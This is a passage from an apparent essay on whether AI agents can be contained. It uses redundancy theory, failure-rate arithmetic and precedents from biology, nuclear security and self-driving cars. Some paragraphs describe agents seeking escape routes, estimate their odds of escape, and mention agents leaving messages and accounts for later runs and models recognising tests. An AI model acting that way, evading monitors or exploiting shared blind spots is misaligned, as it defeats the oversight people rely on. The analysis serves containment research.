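Sagan later made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites, warning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, guards may relax because they expect others to be watching, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many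 Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan had shown only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to use, and that more guards might still improve security substantially. Bunn is right that the possibility of backfiring does not make it likely. The table also supports him, since three barriers with a shared fault are still about 20 times better than one.

To use the formulas, an organisation would first have to decide what counts as a trial. For an AI agent, it might be a whole run, an hour of work or a single command. The organisation would then have to measure how often each barrier fails, including failures that are easy to miss because the other barriers held. The shared fraction β is harder to measure. At the rates in the example, a common failure occurs about once in 2,000 trials, so seeing ten would take about 20,000. Confirming the one-in-a-million figure directly would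 take about three million trials without a breach.

The formula for n trials also assumes that the trials are independent, but a wrong network setting can persist through a whole series of tests. If there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that such a setting exposes all 1,000 runs in a series, the chance of a breach is much lower than 39%, but any breach affects every run. The average number of breaches is the same as with independent trials.

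### Where AI differs from the precedents

Both theories are based on power stations, aircraft and weapons, and most of the older cases of failed containment involve germs, plants or conventional software. AI differs from all of these in ways that could make it harder or easier to contain.

Copying makes AI harder to contain. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI's consequences to those of nuclear technology, but notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their parameters. Training a leading model still requires many scarce chips, but anyone who obtains the finished parameters can skip that step, so a single theft or release can undo years of control over the chips.

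A contained AI agent may also look for a way out, which no virus or grass seed does. This undermines the assumption that a barrier has a fixed failure rate. If each route an agent tries has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of escape and 100 attempts give nearly 10%. A more capable agent may choose better routes, so years of safe tests with weak models are poor evidence about the next model. In 2026, agents left messages and accounts for later agents, so one run can make the next more dangerous. Spies and dishonest employees are closer precedents than escaped organisms, though people cannot make thousands of attempts in an afternoon.

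Other differences make containment easier. Developers train and run the most capable models in large computing facilities, which governments can find and inspect. Sastry and colleagues have argued that chips offer a point of control because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged that chips are harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive. Control over large facilities is most useful before a model exists, or while it runs only on its developer's machines.

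Developers can also log every command an agent issues, whereas nobody can record the path of every virus particle in a laboratory. But logs help with containment only if someone reads them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their safety drivers' behavior, but American accident investigators found that "they rarely did so". A language model can read far more logs than any manager, though it may share blind spots with the agent it monitors.

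A developer can switch off an agent within seconds, while Scotts spent more than a decade removing bentgrass. But switching off an agent works only if it runs on computers the developer controls and someone decides to stop it in time. In a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, which Raji and Dobbe also discuss, the driver could have overridden the car's driving system but did not, partly because he relied on it too much. Switching off an agent also does not undo what it has already done to other people's computers.

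The most useful advantage may be that AI developers can repeat their tests. They can run an agent thousands of times in a simulation, disable one barrier and see whether the others hold. This would let them estimate p and β instead of guessing. Biologists could not safely do the same with smallpox. The estimates would still apply outside the simulation only if the agent behaved the same way there, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

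### The dispute over analogies

Scholars disagree about how much any of this history can teach. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and summarised the objections to doing so. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is hard to detect because it is digital, and that private companies do much of the work that governments did for the bomb. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas few doubted the bomb's danger after Hiroshima. Because AI changes quickly, an agency modelled on nuclear inspection could end up supervising technology that developers had already replaced.

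Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison. She argues that it can help people borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies and make ambitious proposals respectable, none of which requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. For example, AI negotiators can learn from the failure of a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

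Her defence is convincing for diplomacy but supports claims about containment less well, because a proposal can become respectable without being likely to work. A past failure is a warning only if its cause is also present in the new case. Rivals still distrust agreements that lock in someone else's lead, so the lesson of 1946 probably still applies. The need for fissile material long delayed would-be nuclear states, but a similar delay would apply only to people who have to train a model themselves.

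The review also cannot show how divided scholars are over the nuclear comparison. Hatz included only works that examined a nuclear case in enough depth and drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Scholars who think the comparison is useless are less likely to write such works. Some who do use it are cautious. Ord warned that history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the early nuclear age is a single case.

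Raji and Dobbe argue that researchers should check their ideas about AI safety against real failures of AI systems, because theoretical accounts overlook ordinary mistakes in building and supervising those systems. The Uber crash is a better guide to how engineers supervise an AI system than a nuclear reactor is. But real cases involving capable agents are recent, few and mostly described by the companies responsible, so older failures still provide some evidence.

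Older cases are most informative where the same mistake recurs in fields that have little else in common. In three such cases, people relied on a barrier that was not there. Laboratory staff in Beijing believed that a batch of SARS virus was dead, NORAD meant to keep its simulated attack on an offline system, and Anthropic believed that its test environments had no internet access.
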